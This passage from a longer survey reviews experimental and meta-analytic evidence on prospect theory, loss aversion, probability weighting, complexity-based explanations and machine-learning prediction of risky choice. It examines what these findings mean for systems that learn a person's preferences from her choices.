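The right-hand sides are identical, so v(x₂) − v(130) equals v(130) − v(100), whatever π is. If x₂ is $170, the $40 step from $130 to $170 is worth only as much to her as the $30 step from $100 to $130, so her curve is getting flatter. Equal steps would mean a straight line. The same questions work for losses, where growing steps mean a convex curve.

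The researcher doesn't have to assume a formula for v or for the weights, and the method works whether Marta follows expected utility or prospect theory. But each answer becomes part of the next question, so her mistakes carry forward.

Mohammed Abdellaoui applied the method to both gains and losses in a 2000 study, and several other teams have used it since. Concave curves are usually the most common for gains and convex ones for losses, which supports the S-shape. But some people have straight lines on each side, others have curves that bend the other way, and the pattern is generally less clear for losses than for gains.

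The losses in this research were also hypothetical. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) reports that Abdellaoui paid people according to their choices about gains but not about losses, and that Fennema and van Assen, Etchart-Vincent, and Booij and van de Kuilen paid for neither. The 19-country replication cites evidence that real money changes people's answers very little, but the evidence on the curve for losses is weak if it comes mostly from people who had no money at stake.

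Harrison and Swarthout ran an experiment with real payments and fitted cumulative prospect theory to the pooled choices of 177 undergraduates. The curve for gains was concave, with a power of about 0.79 (Tversky and Kahneman's median was 0.88). The power for losses was about 0.94, which is within the margin of error of a straight line, so they found the S-shape's bend for gains but no clear bend for losses. These estimates depend on assuming a formula, which the trade-off method avoids.

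### The dispute over mixed gambles

In 2002 Moshe Levy and Haim Levy tried to test the S-shape with gambles that combine gains and losses. In one problem, people chose between F and G:

- F is an even chance of gaining $4,500 or losing $3,000.
- G is a 75 per cent chance of gaining $3,000 and a 25 per cent chance of losing $6,000.

Both are worth $750 on average, and about 70 per cent of people chose F.

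If people take probabilities at face value, nobody with an S-shaped curve should prefer F. The curve is concave for gains, and $3,000 is two-thirds of $4,500, so gaining $3,000 has more than two-thirds of the value. G's 75 per cent chance of $3,000 is therefore better than F's 50 per cent chance of $4,500. Because the curve is convex for losses, losing $6,000 is less than twice as bad as losing $3,000, so G's 25 per cent chance of the larger loss is better than F's 50 per cent chance of the smaller one. Loss aversion can't change this, since it multiplies the losses in both gambles by the same number. Levy and Levy concluded that most people's curves bend the opposite way, like Markowitz's.

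Wakker replied in 2003 that Levy and Levy had ignored probability weighting and that their data in fact supported prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates show how much difference the weights make. The amounts here are in thousands of dollars, which doesn't affect the ranking.

| Gamble | Gain | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, probabilities at face value | 1.9 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| G, probabilities at face value | 2.0 | −2.7 | −0.7 |
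| F, with weights | 1.6 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| G, with weights | 1.5 | −3.2 | −1.7 |

The weights reduce G's 75 per cent chance of a gain to 0.57 and raise its 25 per cent chance of a loss to 0.29. They reduce F's chances of both a gain and a loss. With the weights included, F is better than G for both gains and losses.

Wakker was right that choosing F is no evidence against prospect theory, but it's weak evidence for the S-shape, because Markowitz's curve can predict the same choice without probability weighting. An observer can infer the curve's shape from this kind of choice only if she already knows the weights. A learner that used the stated probabilities as the weights would make the same inference as Levy and Levy, and would get the curve backwards for anyone who fits the 1992 estimates.

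### How strong is loss aversion?

Many researchers still use Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for λ. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.97, higher than the median of 1.69 because of a few very high estimates. The journal version (2024) adjusted for the precision of the estimates and for articles that report several of them, and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean is between 1.82 and 2.10.

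That range is narrow because there are so many estimates, even though they vary from below 1 to about 6. Few features of the studies are strongly related to the differences. About 94 per cent of the estimates are above 1, but most summarise a whole group, so this doesn't mean that 94 per cent of people are loss averse. In some laboratory studies that measure each participant separately, about a quarter give *more* weight to gains than to losses.

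Brown and colleagues describe two other meta-analyses that found lower averages. Neumann and Böckenholt used 109 estimates of how shoppers choose between brands, and found 1.49 in a basic model and 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. Walasek and colleagues found 1.31 for gambles with money.

The gap between 1.31 and 1.955 has at least two causes. First, Walasek and colleagues took their 19 estimates, from 17 articles, only from published experiments on mixed gambles for which they could get the original data, and they excluded experiments that adapted each question to the participant's earlier answers. Second, they fitted the same version of cumulative prospect theory to every dataset, whereas Brown and colleagues used the estimates reported in each article, which were based on various value functions and several definitions of λ.

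The definition matters because λ depends on the unit of money if the powers α and η differ. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies λ by 100^(α − η). With α at 0.88 and η at 0.78, someone whose λ is 2 in dollars has a λ of about 3.2 in cents, although her choices haven't changed. Walasek and colleagues avoided this by setting the two powers equal, but not every study in the larger collection did.

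Neither average is clearly better. Using a single model makes the numbers comparable, but 17 articles is a small and possibly unusual selection. The choice makes a noticeable difference to a learner. With the other 1992 estimates unchanged, Marta needs a possible gain of $274 to risk $100 on an even chance if λ is 2.25, $234 if it is 1.955, and $148 if it is 1.31.

The number also seems to depend on which questions people are asked. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* defends an earlier finding that experimenters can make measured loss aversion vanish or reverse by changing the range of gains and losses they offer. The size of the stakes may also matter. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Zeif and Yechiam reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion for small amounts when they used the original study's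 design. In five studies of their own, with 2,001 participants, they presented matching gains and losses in random order and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

### Which model fits which person?

Prospect theory could describe some people well and others poorly. To find out, researchers have to fit rival models to each person's choices, including choices about losses, and few had done so with real money. Harrison and Swarthout gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 pairs of gambles each and paid out on one randomly chosen pair.

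Their main rival to cumulative prospect theory was **rank-dependent utility**, which grew out of Quiggin's 1982 method. It also weights outcomes by their rank, but it has a single utility curve, with no reference point or loss aversion.

Experimenters can't easily take money from volunteers, so Harrison and Swarthout gave participants money and framed some outcomes as losses from it. Losses could reach $70 for the undergraduates and $500 for the MBA students. Suppose a student gets $70 and then faces an even chance of losing all of it. If she follows prospect theory, with the $70 as her reference point, she sees a possible loss of $70. She might instead notice that she will go home with either $70 or nothing, and treat the gamble as an even chance of winning $70. Most participants chose as if they saw the gambles in this second way.

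When Harrison and Swarthout compared only models that have no reference point, rank-dependent utility was the best fit for about 60 per cent of the undergraduates, and expected utility for just over 25 per cent. When they added cumulative prospect theory, the results changed little, because that model was the best fit for almost nobody.

However, the participants had only just received the money from the experimenters, and people may not feel the loss of such money as they would the loss of their own. Harrison and Swarthout therefore repeated the experiment with 58 undergraduates who first earned $80 by answering quiz questions. The estimate of λ rose from 1.34 to 1.76, the curve for losses became more convex, and more people fitted cumulative prospect theory, though rank-dependent utility was still the most common best fit. The quiz was deliberately easy, and Harrison and Swarthout accept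 that a defender of prospect theory could dismiss the $80 as another gift. Their conclusions are the same in the published version (Harrison and Swarthout, 2023).

These results probably understate the case for prospect theory. Only 32 of the 100 pairs involved losses. On the other 68, cumulative prospect theory and rank-dependent utility are the same model, so those choices couldn't distinguish between them. Harrison and Swarthout also classified a person under prospect theory only if it fitted their choices better than the rival model by a statistically significant margin. With 100 choices per person, the margin was seldom significant, so most people whom prospect theory fitted better were still assigned to other models.

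The results for the undergraduates' pooled choices are more mixed. Cumulative prospect theory matched 76 per cent of the choices, against 73 per cent for rank-dependent utility and 71 per cent for expected utility, and it also did better in tests that compared the models choice by choice. But rank-dependent utility had the highest likelihood, meaning that it gave the highest probability to the full set of choices, and prospect theory ranked below expected utility on that measure.

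Glenn Harrison and Don Ross came to a similar view in *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory* (2017), using earlier studies and new experiments. They hold that different models describe different people, and that where expected utility fails, rank-dependent utility describes more choices than cumulative prospect theory. They also claim that probability weighting causes most of the behaviour that looks like loss aversion.

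Marta's refusal of an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 shows how that could happen. Suppose she values every dollar equally, whether won or lost, but gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42. In rank-dependent utility the weights add to 1, so the worse outcome gets 0.58. The bet is then worth 0.42 × 110 − 0.58 × 100, or about −$12, and she turns it down. She would need a possible gain of about $138 to risk $100.

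Harrison and Swarthout's pooled estimates don't fit this explanation very well. Their best-fitting weights under rank-dependent utility were optimistic, favouring the better outcomes, and a strongly concave utility curve accounted for people's caution. The two explanations also differ outside gambling, because loss aversion should make Marta reluctant to give up something she owns even in a trade with no risk, while pessimistic probability weighting alone gives her no reason to be reluctant.

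## Experiments on what produces the patterns

Suppose Marta will pay $6 for a 10 per cent chance of $25, which pays $2.50 on average. She may like long shots, in which case a system that spends money for her should buy them at that price. Or she may want to pay no more than the average payout but have trouble working out that it is only $2.50. Her choice would be the same either way, so experimenters have tried to separate the explanations by changing the task.

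### Does an outcome's weight depend on its rank?

In cumulative prospect theory, the weight of an outcome depends on whether it is the best, the worst or somewhere in between. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested this assumption with three-prize gambles. In one gamble, a participant had a 40 per cent chance of X dollars, a 30 per cent chance of $24 and a 30 per cent chance of $18. The experimenters raised the $24 to $29 and asked how far they could cut the $18 before the new gamble was no better than the old one. They repeated the question with different values of X.

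If Marta follows expected utility theory, her answer shouldn't depend on X, which is the same in the old and new gambles. The 1979 version of prospect theory, extended to three prizes as Bernheim and Sprenger do, makes the same prediction. In the cumulative version, X matters because it affects the rank of the $24. When X is $30 or more, the $24 is the middle prize, and Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates give it a weight of 0.16. When X is between $18 and $24, the $24 is the best prize and has a weight of 0.32. The $18 has a weight of 0.47 in both cases. If Marta's value curve is nearly straight over such small amounts, she should accept a cut of about $1.76 when X is high and $3.41 when X is low.

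Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no change. The average cut moved by 3 per cent at most, and they ruled out a change of more than 7 per cent in the weights. Weighting functions estimated from conventional gambles predicted changes of 22 to 46 per cent. Participants' answers to the same questions changed unevenly as the probabilities changed, so they weren't simply taking probabilities at face value.

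People may have ignored X because it appeared in both gambles, so Bernheim and Sprenger ran a version in which all three prizes changed. They again found no effect of rank. They argue that their results also count against Kőszegi and Rabin's model because it makes similar predictions for these gambles. In that model, people compare each outcome with every outcome they might have got.

This seems to favour weighting each probability separately, as the 1979 version of prospect theory does. But that method predicts that people will value a gamble more if one of its prizes is split in two, say by replacing a 60 per cent chance of $30 with a 30 per cent chance of $31 and a 30 per cent chance of $29. Bernheim and Sprenger tried such splits, and people valued the gambles less. They suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand. This could also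 explain the appeal of a sure thing, which has only one outcome.

Peter Wakker, who had worked on rank dependence for decades, disputed nearly all of this. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) argues that changes of a few dollars gave people too little reason to think, and that long runs of similar questions encouraged them to use a rule of thumb. He and two colleagues had used a similar method in 2007 with differences of at least €20. They mostly found that rank mattered, although the weights sometimes changed when the ranks hadn't. However, their participants didn't know the probabilities, so their study wasn't the same experiment with larger amounts.

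Bernheim, Sprenger and a colleague repeated part of their experiment in 2022 with clearer instructions and got the same result. Wakker replied that most of the differences were still small and that only one participant in twenty received a payment based on their choices.

Wakker also counted earlier findings on whether people prefer gambles with fewer outcomes. Three papers mostly found that they do, nine mostly found the opposite, and five found a roughly even mix. This makes a general aversion to complexity, in Bernheim and Sprenger's sense, a poor replacement for rank. Weighting each probability separately is no better, because it gives absurd values to gambles with many outcomes.

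Wakker may be right that people use rules of thumb for low-stakes choices, but a value learner often has to learn from those choices, and it would predict them badly if it assumed that rank matters. Wakker lists 59 reported violations of prospect theory, and defends it partly by arguing that nobody has a better alternative.

### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk from gambles and tried to keep everything else the same. He described each gamble to participants as 100 boxes of money, one of which is opened at random. If 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, the gamble gives a 90 per cent chance of $25. He then offered the same participants a "mirror" of the gamble, which pays the total in all the boxes divided by 100. For these boxes the mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so anyone who wants more money should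 value it at $22.50, whatever their attitude to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and 12 mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of alternatives. They undervalued mirrors in which most boxes held $25 and overvalued mirrors in which few did, and the errors reversed for losses. The full fourfold pattern appeared in the mirrors, about 97 per cent as strong as in the gambles.

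Oprea also found something like loss aversion. The mirror of an even chance to win X dollars or lose $10 pays (X − 10)/2 dollars, so accepting it always makes money when X is more than 10. People nevertheless required a considerably higher X before they would accept. By one measure, this tendency was about 80 per cent as strong for mirrors as for gambles.

The more strongly people showed these patterns in the gambles, the more strongly they tended to show them in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If a taste for or against risk caused the patterns, people should show them in the gambles but not in the mirrors, and only 14 per cent of participants did so.

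Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the patterns. Stakes and training mattered more. Among 113 university students playing for five times as much, the fourfold pattern was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes, which people make because valuing something that comes in many pieces takes effort. If so, a learner that treats probability weights as part of Marta's values would be learning her mistakes.

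### The dispute over the mirrors

Oprea's instructions included four questions about how a gamble pays and four about how a mirror pays, each with three possible answers. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found that 75 per cent of participants got at least one wrong. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

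Uri Simonsohn made this argument on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Some of Oprea's participants valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it. About 3 per cent of people made this kind of mistake in earlier experiments, compared with 21 per cent of Oprea's participants and 12 per cent of those participants who had answered every question correctly.

Careless answers bias the results of this kind of experiment. Someone who picks at random from a list of amounts from $0 to $25 gives an average answer of $12.50, which is far too high for a 10 per cent chance and far too low for a 90 per cent chance. Her answers would resemble probability weighting even though she ignored the probabilities. According to a revised version of the comment, the same noise explains the correlation between gambles and mirrors, since people confused by one are likely to be confused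 by the other.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the same quarter of participants who made no errors, the *average* valuation of every mirror still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and he reports that about three-quarters of the departures went that way. He adds that the questions were meant to train participants, who saw corrections and made fewer errors as they went along, and that the correlation is similarly strong among those who made none. In a shorter reply, he denies that his paper rejects prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

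The lopsided errors are inconclusive, because careless answers would be lopsided too. On a list from $0 to $25, random answers would be too high nine times in ten for a 10 per cent chance, and too low three times in four for a 75 per cent chance. The correlation is also inconclusive, because someone who gets eight questions right may not pay attention through the next 28 tasks.

Asking people to choose between two options avoids part of this problem, because random answers then push the results towards an even split. Experiments with such choices have had conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between gambles. Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

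For *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with more than 4,000 people and checked whether participants understood each task. In a typical risky task, people chose between $23 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30. In the riskless counterpart, they chose between $23 and an option that paid "0.8 × $30", or $24. The experimenters described every option as a bag of coloured tickets, but in the riskless tasks all the tickets in a bag paid the same amount.

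The certain amount was a dollar above the average payout half the time and a dollar below it the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take it in 50 per cent of the tasks. One group, which made all its choices before answering any questions about the bags, took the certain amount in 76 per cent of the risky tasks and the amount that needed no calculation in 64 per cent of the riskless ones. This resembles Oprea's result.

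Other participants had to write down the chance and the payment for each ticket colour just before they chose. They took the certain amount in 74 per cent of the risky tasks, so they were still cautious about real gambles. But their error rate in the riskless tasks was 11 per cent, against 24 per cent in the first group. Those who filled in the riskless table correctly made the right choice 97 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who didn't.

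Filling in a table might also make people think harder, so a lower error rate doesn't prove that they had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran another version that replaced the tables with a notice in a red box that the task involved no risk. The riskless pattern was again much weaker. They conclude that the similarity between the two kinds of task came mainly from people who thought they were gambling when they weren't.

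This is good evidence against treating all caution about gambles as a mistake. But it covers only gains, so it doesn't show what caused the apparent loss aversion in Oprea's mirrors. Understanding the odds also doesn't guarantee a good choice. A quarter of the wrong answers in the riskless tasks came from people who had filled in their tables correctly.

The dispute also shows how easily careless answers could mislead a learner. Suppose Marta values a 10 per cent chance of $25 correctly, at $2.50, seven times out of ten, and picks a random number between $0 and $25 the other three times. Her average answer is $5.50. A learner that expected random errors to cancel out would conclude that she treats a 10 per cent chance like a 22 per cent chance.

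### Noisy perception of numbers

Marta might also give an answer near $5.50 every time without being careless. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford, 2021) proposes that people perceive sums of money imprecisely, much as they perceive brightness or distance. A person who knows that her impression is unreliable can make her guesses more accurate on average by combining it with what she knows about the amounts that usually come up. But this also makes large amounts seem smaller and small amounts seem larger than they are.

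In the model, her impression of an amount is its logarithm plus a random error. Let ν be the spread of the errors, and σ the spread of the amounts she normally meets, also in logarithms. The share of her estimate that comes from the impression itself is

s = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and the rest comes from what is usual. If one amount is twice another, it typically seems only 2^s times as large. Marta then compares the estimated prize, multiplied by its probability p, with her estimate of the certain amount. She is equally likely to choose either when

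prize / certain amount = (1/p)^(1/s)

If she perceives amounts perfectly, s is 1, and she needs a prize of $20 to give up $10 for an even chance of winning it. If her errors are half as spread out as the amounts, s is 0.8, and a prize twice as large seems only 1.74 times as large. She now needs about $23.80, even though she only wants the most money on average.

The model also explains why people are cautious about tiny bets, which Rabin showed utility of wealth can't explain. In the model, caution depends on the ratio between the amounts, and Khaw, Li and Woodford found roughly this in their own experiment, where people chose between certain amounts and risky prizes. The noisy-rational formula doesn't capture the effect, because its noise makes choices less consistent without changing which option a person usually prefers, whereas in this model the noise makes Marta cautious. A learner that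 used the formula would attribute her caution to a concave value curve, and would keep choosing safe options for her even when it could calculate the averages exactly.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber apply a similar idea to probabilities. In their account, people who are unsure how to turn a probability into a valuation stay too close to an intermediate answer. Suppose Marta gives 70 per cent weight to the stated probability and 30 per cent to a default of one half. She treats a 10 per cent chance as 22 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 78 per cent. She does the same for losses, so the full fourfold pattern appears without an S-shaped curve.

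Her average answers are the same as if she had chosen at random three times in ten. A learner could tell the difference only by asking her the same question repeatedly. Random answers would scatter over the whole list, while answers drawn towards a default would cluster around $5.50.

Enke and Graeber measure the doubt directly by asking people how certain they are that they made their best decision. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026), they give the main finding of this research as that less certain people respond less to changes in the problem, as the account predicts.

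But Bernheim and colleagues found that people who were less confident in their risky choices were also less cautious. Those who rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 took the safer option 43 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for everyone else. One would expect the reverse if low confidence reflected imprecision and imprecision made people cautious. They also asked 600 people why they were less than fully confident. In half of the risky choices, the top reason was that the person couldn't know what the chosen option would pay. This suggests that people were reporting the risk of bad luck rather than doubt about their decision.

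Enke and Graeber repeated this survey with 206 people and asked those who gave that reason what they meant by it. In 74 per cent of the answers where it was the top reason, people said the risk had made it hard to know which decision was best. This is only suggestive, since people may pick the more thoughtful-sounding explanation when they see it next to the other one.

Their analysis of older data relies on people's choices rather than what they say about themselves. It covers 948 choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, each of which participants faced five times. The wider the spread of the gamble's outcomes, the more inconsistently people chose (the correlation was 0.53). A learner that assumes the same amount of noise for every gamble could mistake this inconsistency for evidence that the two options are nearly equal in value.

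### Changing the range of gains and losses

Experimenters can also change what people have recently seen. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart asked people to accept or reject 50-50 gambles between winning one amount and losing another. Groups that saw gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, ranges similar to those in many earlier experiments, appeared loss averse. When the two ranges were equal, the loss aversion disappeared. When losses went up to $40 and gains only to $20, people seemed to give more weight to gains than to losses.

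Walasek and Stewart's explanation is **decision by sampling**, a theory in which people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they remember. Suppose Marta has seen gains spread evenly from $0 to $40 and losses spread evenly from $0 to $20. A $15 gain is larger than 37.5 per cent of the gains, but a $15 loss is larger than 75 per cent of the losses. The loss therefore counts for twice as much as the gain, as if λ were 2. If the ranges were swapped, the loss would count for half as much as the gain, so neither ratio would be a stable fact about Marta.

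Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had answered different questions, so their values of λ weren't comparable. When they used only the gambles that every group had seen, the estimates no longer differed. Walasek and Stewart, with Timothy Mullett, agreed in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, but pointed out that the groups still accepted very different proportions of the shared gambles. They also found that λ estimated from such choices is unreliable even between random halves of the same set of gambles, so we can't tell from the data whether the range changed people's loss aversion or their general willingness to accept a bet.

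The result is a problem for a learner under either interpretation. A λ fitted to one set of questions may poorly predict Marta's answers to another set, and a developer could unintentionally raise or lower λ.

Other researchers think that loss aversion is real but varies. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues tested 17,720 people in five samples and reported in 2020 that every sample was loss averse. People who knew more about the product or decision were less loss averse. This result and the average of nearly 2 across published studies make it unlikely that loss aversion is only a product of one experimental design. But if many of the published studies offered larger gains than losses, the average may be too high for other settings.

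### Learning the odds from experience

In all of these experiments, people read about the options before choosing. Outside the laboratory, they often learn the odds by trying things. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two situations in 2004. Half of their 100 students read the probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press produced a random outcome from that option. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

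| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |

The rare event in the first choice is winning nothing, and in the second it is winning 32. The students who sampled chose as if they gave these events less weight than the students who read about them did. Many later experiments have found the same difference, known as the **description–experience gap**. Rare events tend to have too much influence when people read about them and too little when people learn about them by sampling.

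Part of the explanation is that people stop early. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times for each option. Someone who samples a 10 per cent chance seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the prize. She may weight probabilities well but have the wrong belief about this one.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, confirmed the gap, although its size depended on the kind of problem. Small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained even when sampling error was almost absent. There were signs that people also weighted probabilities differently after sampling when they chose between a risky and a safe option. More data about what Marta has seen would therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

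*Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) tested 561 people on learned and described choices, though it studied the effect of context, not rare events. In every country, the value people learned for an option depended on the context in which they met it, which led them into worse choices later. Risk aversion in described gambles didn't explain these choices and differed significantly between countries. A system that learns people's preferences therefore shouldn't assume that a risk attitude estimated from written gambles in one country applies in another, or to choices that people make from experience.

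Marta's commute is a choice from experience. If she is new to the street and has driven the motorway on seven mornings, there is about a 21 per cent chance that she has never met a jam, even though the chance of one is one in five each morning. Suppose she has met none and keeps taking the motorway. A navigation app built on the assumption that she knows the odds and overweights rare events, as people do with written gambles, would infer that long delays hardly bother her. It might then send her down the motorway on the day of a job interview.

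## Prediction contests and large datasets

In most of the experiments so far, researchers picked gambles on which the theories disagree, but a value learner has to work with whatever choices people make. Several groups have therefore compared how well models predict large and varied sets of choices, testing them only on problems that were not used to fit them.

### BEAST and the prediction competitions

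Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and other researchers organised open competitions of this kind in 2015 and 2018. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on the second. Its data cover 694,500 decisions by 926 people about 270 pairs of options, including examples of 14 classic patterns such as the Allais choices and loss aversion. People chose 25 times between the two options in each pair they saw, and after the first five choices they began to see what both options had paid. The teams built their models with 210 of the pairs, then predicted how often people would choose each option in the other 60. The organisers withheld the results for those 60 until after the deadline.

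The organisers also gave the teams a model to beat, called BEAST (short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It has no probability weighting function and no S-shaped curve. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, summarise it in one line. A person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payout, and e is a random error. ST is what the gamble pays in a few mental simulations, which can take four forms:

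- The person imagines the worst outcome of each gamble.
- She treats all the outcomes of a gamble as equally likely.
- She notices only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.
- She draws outcomes at their real odds, which favours the option that usually turns out better and so makes regret less likely.

Suppose Marta can choose between an 80 per cent chance of $4 and a certain $3. The gamble pays 20 cents more on average. For simplicity, assume she runs one simulation per choice and makes no random error. If she imagines the worst, she compares $0 with $3 and takes the $3. If she treats winning and losing as equally likely, she takes the gamble half the time, and if she draws at the real odds, she takes it 80 per cent of the time. If she draws at the real odds but notices only gains and losses, a $4 win looks the same as the certain $3, so she takes the gamble for its higher average, again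 80 per cent of the time. If she uses the four forms equally often, she takes the gamble 52.5 per cent of the time, although her best estimate is always that it pays more on average.

Twenty teams submitted models to the 2018 competition. The organisers scored each model by how many people's choices you would have to observe before their average predicted the next person better than the model did. The winning model scored about 24. It used a standard machine learning method that adds together many small decision trees, and its inputs included BEAST's own prediction and 13 features based on BEAST's parts. The runner-up, a variant of BEAST with no machine learning, scored about 23, which wasn't significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored about 15 and came sixteenth. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of BEAST alone, so the machine learning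 mostly made small corrections to BEAST's predictions.

Plonsky and colleagues compared several models on 48 pairs of options with stated odds, using only the choices people made before they saw any results. BEAST's predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for cumulative prospect theory and 21 for decision by sampling. BEAST did better than both even though its main assumptions are about how people respond to feedback. But its parameters came from a larger set of choices than its rivals' did, and 48 pairs is a small test.

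Plonsky and colleagues suggest that classical theories do badly because they assume people understand and believe the odds they read. If the researchers are right, some of what looks like an attitude to risk when people choose between written gambles is doubt about the description.

Stuart Russell, who co-invented inverse reinforcement learning, was one of the five members of the winning team. He also co-wrote the paper by Bourgin and colleagues, which mentions AI systems better aligned with human preferences as one use for good predictions of human choice.

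### Nearly ten thousand problems

Machine learning without theory may have failed in the competitions because 210 pairs are too few to learn from. Bourgin and colleagues tried to overcome this shortage by using BEAST to predict people's choices in tens of thousands of invented problems. They trained a neural network on these predictions, then adjusted it using the small sets of real choices. The network predicted better than any earlier model on the data from both competitions. They also began collecting a much larger dataset of real choices.

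Several of the same researchers, including Peterson and Bourgin but not Russell, published the main analysis of the larger dataset in 2021 as *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. It used 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. Participants received money according to one randomly selected gamble.

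Peterson and colleagues let neural networks find the best curves each theory allows, so that the test of a theory would not depend on a particular formula. For expected utility, a network could give the utility curve any smooth shape, but the model had to use the stated probabilities unchanged. For prospect theory, a second network could also replace each probability with a weight. They then removed the restrictions step by step, until a single network took in every number in both gambles and could combine them in any way. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so, and repeated this 50 times.

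The table gives the share of new problems on which each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

| Model | What the networks could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility curve and one weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, and when to use which | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Any way of combining the numbers in both gambles | 84.81% |

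In 1,000 new problems, the unrestricted network would correctly predict the majority choice about 34 more times than expected utility would. That is a fairly small difference, although counting correct predictions doesn't measure how far each one was from the actual percentages.

Cumulative prospect theory predicted better than the version that weights each probability separately when data were as limited as in earlier experiments, but slightly worse with the full dataset. One possible reason is that the cumulative version can never favour a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative. This restriction helps when data are scarce, but hurts when there are enough data to show that people sometimes choose such gambles. The result is also consistent with Bernheim and Sprenger, who found no effect of rank.

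The weighting function the network learned gives too much weight to medium and low probabilities, as in prospect theory, but the distortion is much smaller than in most earlier estimates. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. Classic studies concentrated on gambles where people's choices depart from expected utility, so a learner that took its weights from those studies would probably overcorrect on ordinary choices.

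### When the value of a gamble depends on the alternative

The biggest improvement came when the researchers let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Letting the utility of each outcome depend on the other outcomes in the same gamble helped only a little, but letting it depend on the outcomes in both gambles helped a great deal. Letting the weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles then added little.

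This complicates value learning because the noisy-rational formula assumes that A has the same value whatever B is. If Marta values the motorway differently when the alternative is a train, the value a learner infers from her choices between roads may be wrong when she chooses between road and rail.

The mixture of theories is an attempt to describe these effects in familiar terms. It contains two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion, and two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights low probabilities. Other networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves and the weighting functions are blended. The best predictors of which utility curve the model uses are the largest outcome, the smallest outcome and how much the outcomes vary. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of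 the other, the model doesn't use the curves or weights and instead predicts a fixed chance that people will choose the worse gamble.

These results describe percentages of people, so a blend of two curves could fit them even if nobody switched between the curves. This would happen if, for example, half of all people were loss averse and half weren't. Peterson and colleagues therefore also fitted the mixture to each participant separately. Its squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, only about 8 per cent lower than the 0.063 for the best conventional version of prospect theory.

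BEAST alone was less accurate than the unrestricted network once there were thousands of problems to train on. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) tests BEAST-GB, the competition winner that adds machine learning to BEAST, on two large datasets. BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than carrying over the results from another setting did. So theory still helps when data are plentiful, but the theory that helped here was BEAST, which doesn't use prospect theory's value function or its weights.

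### Gambles described in words

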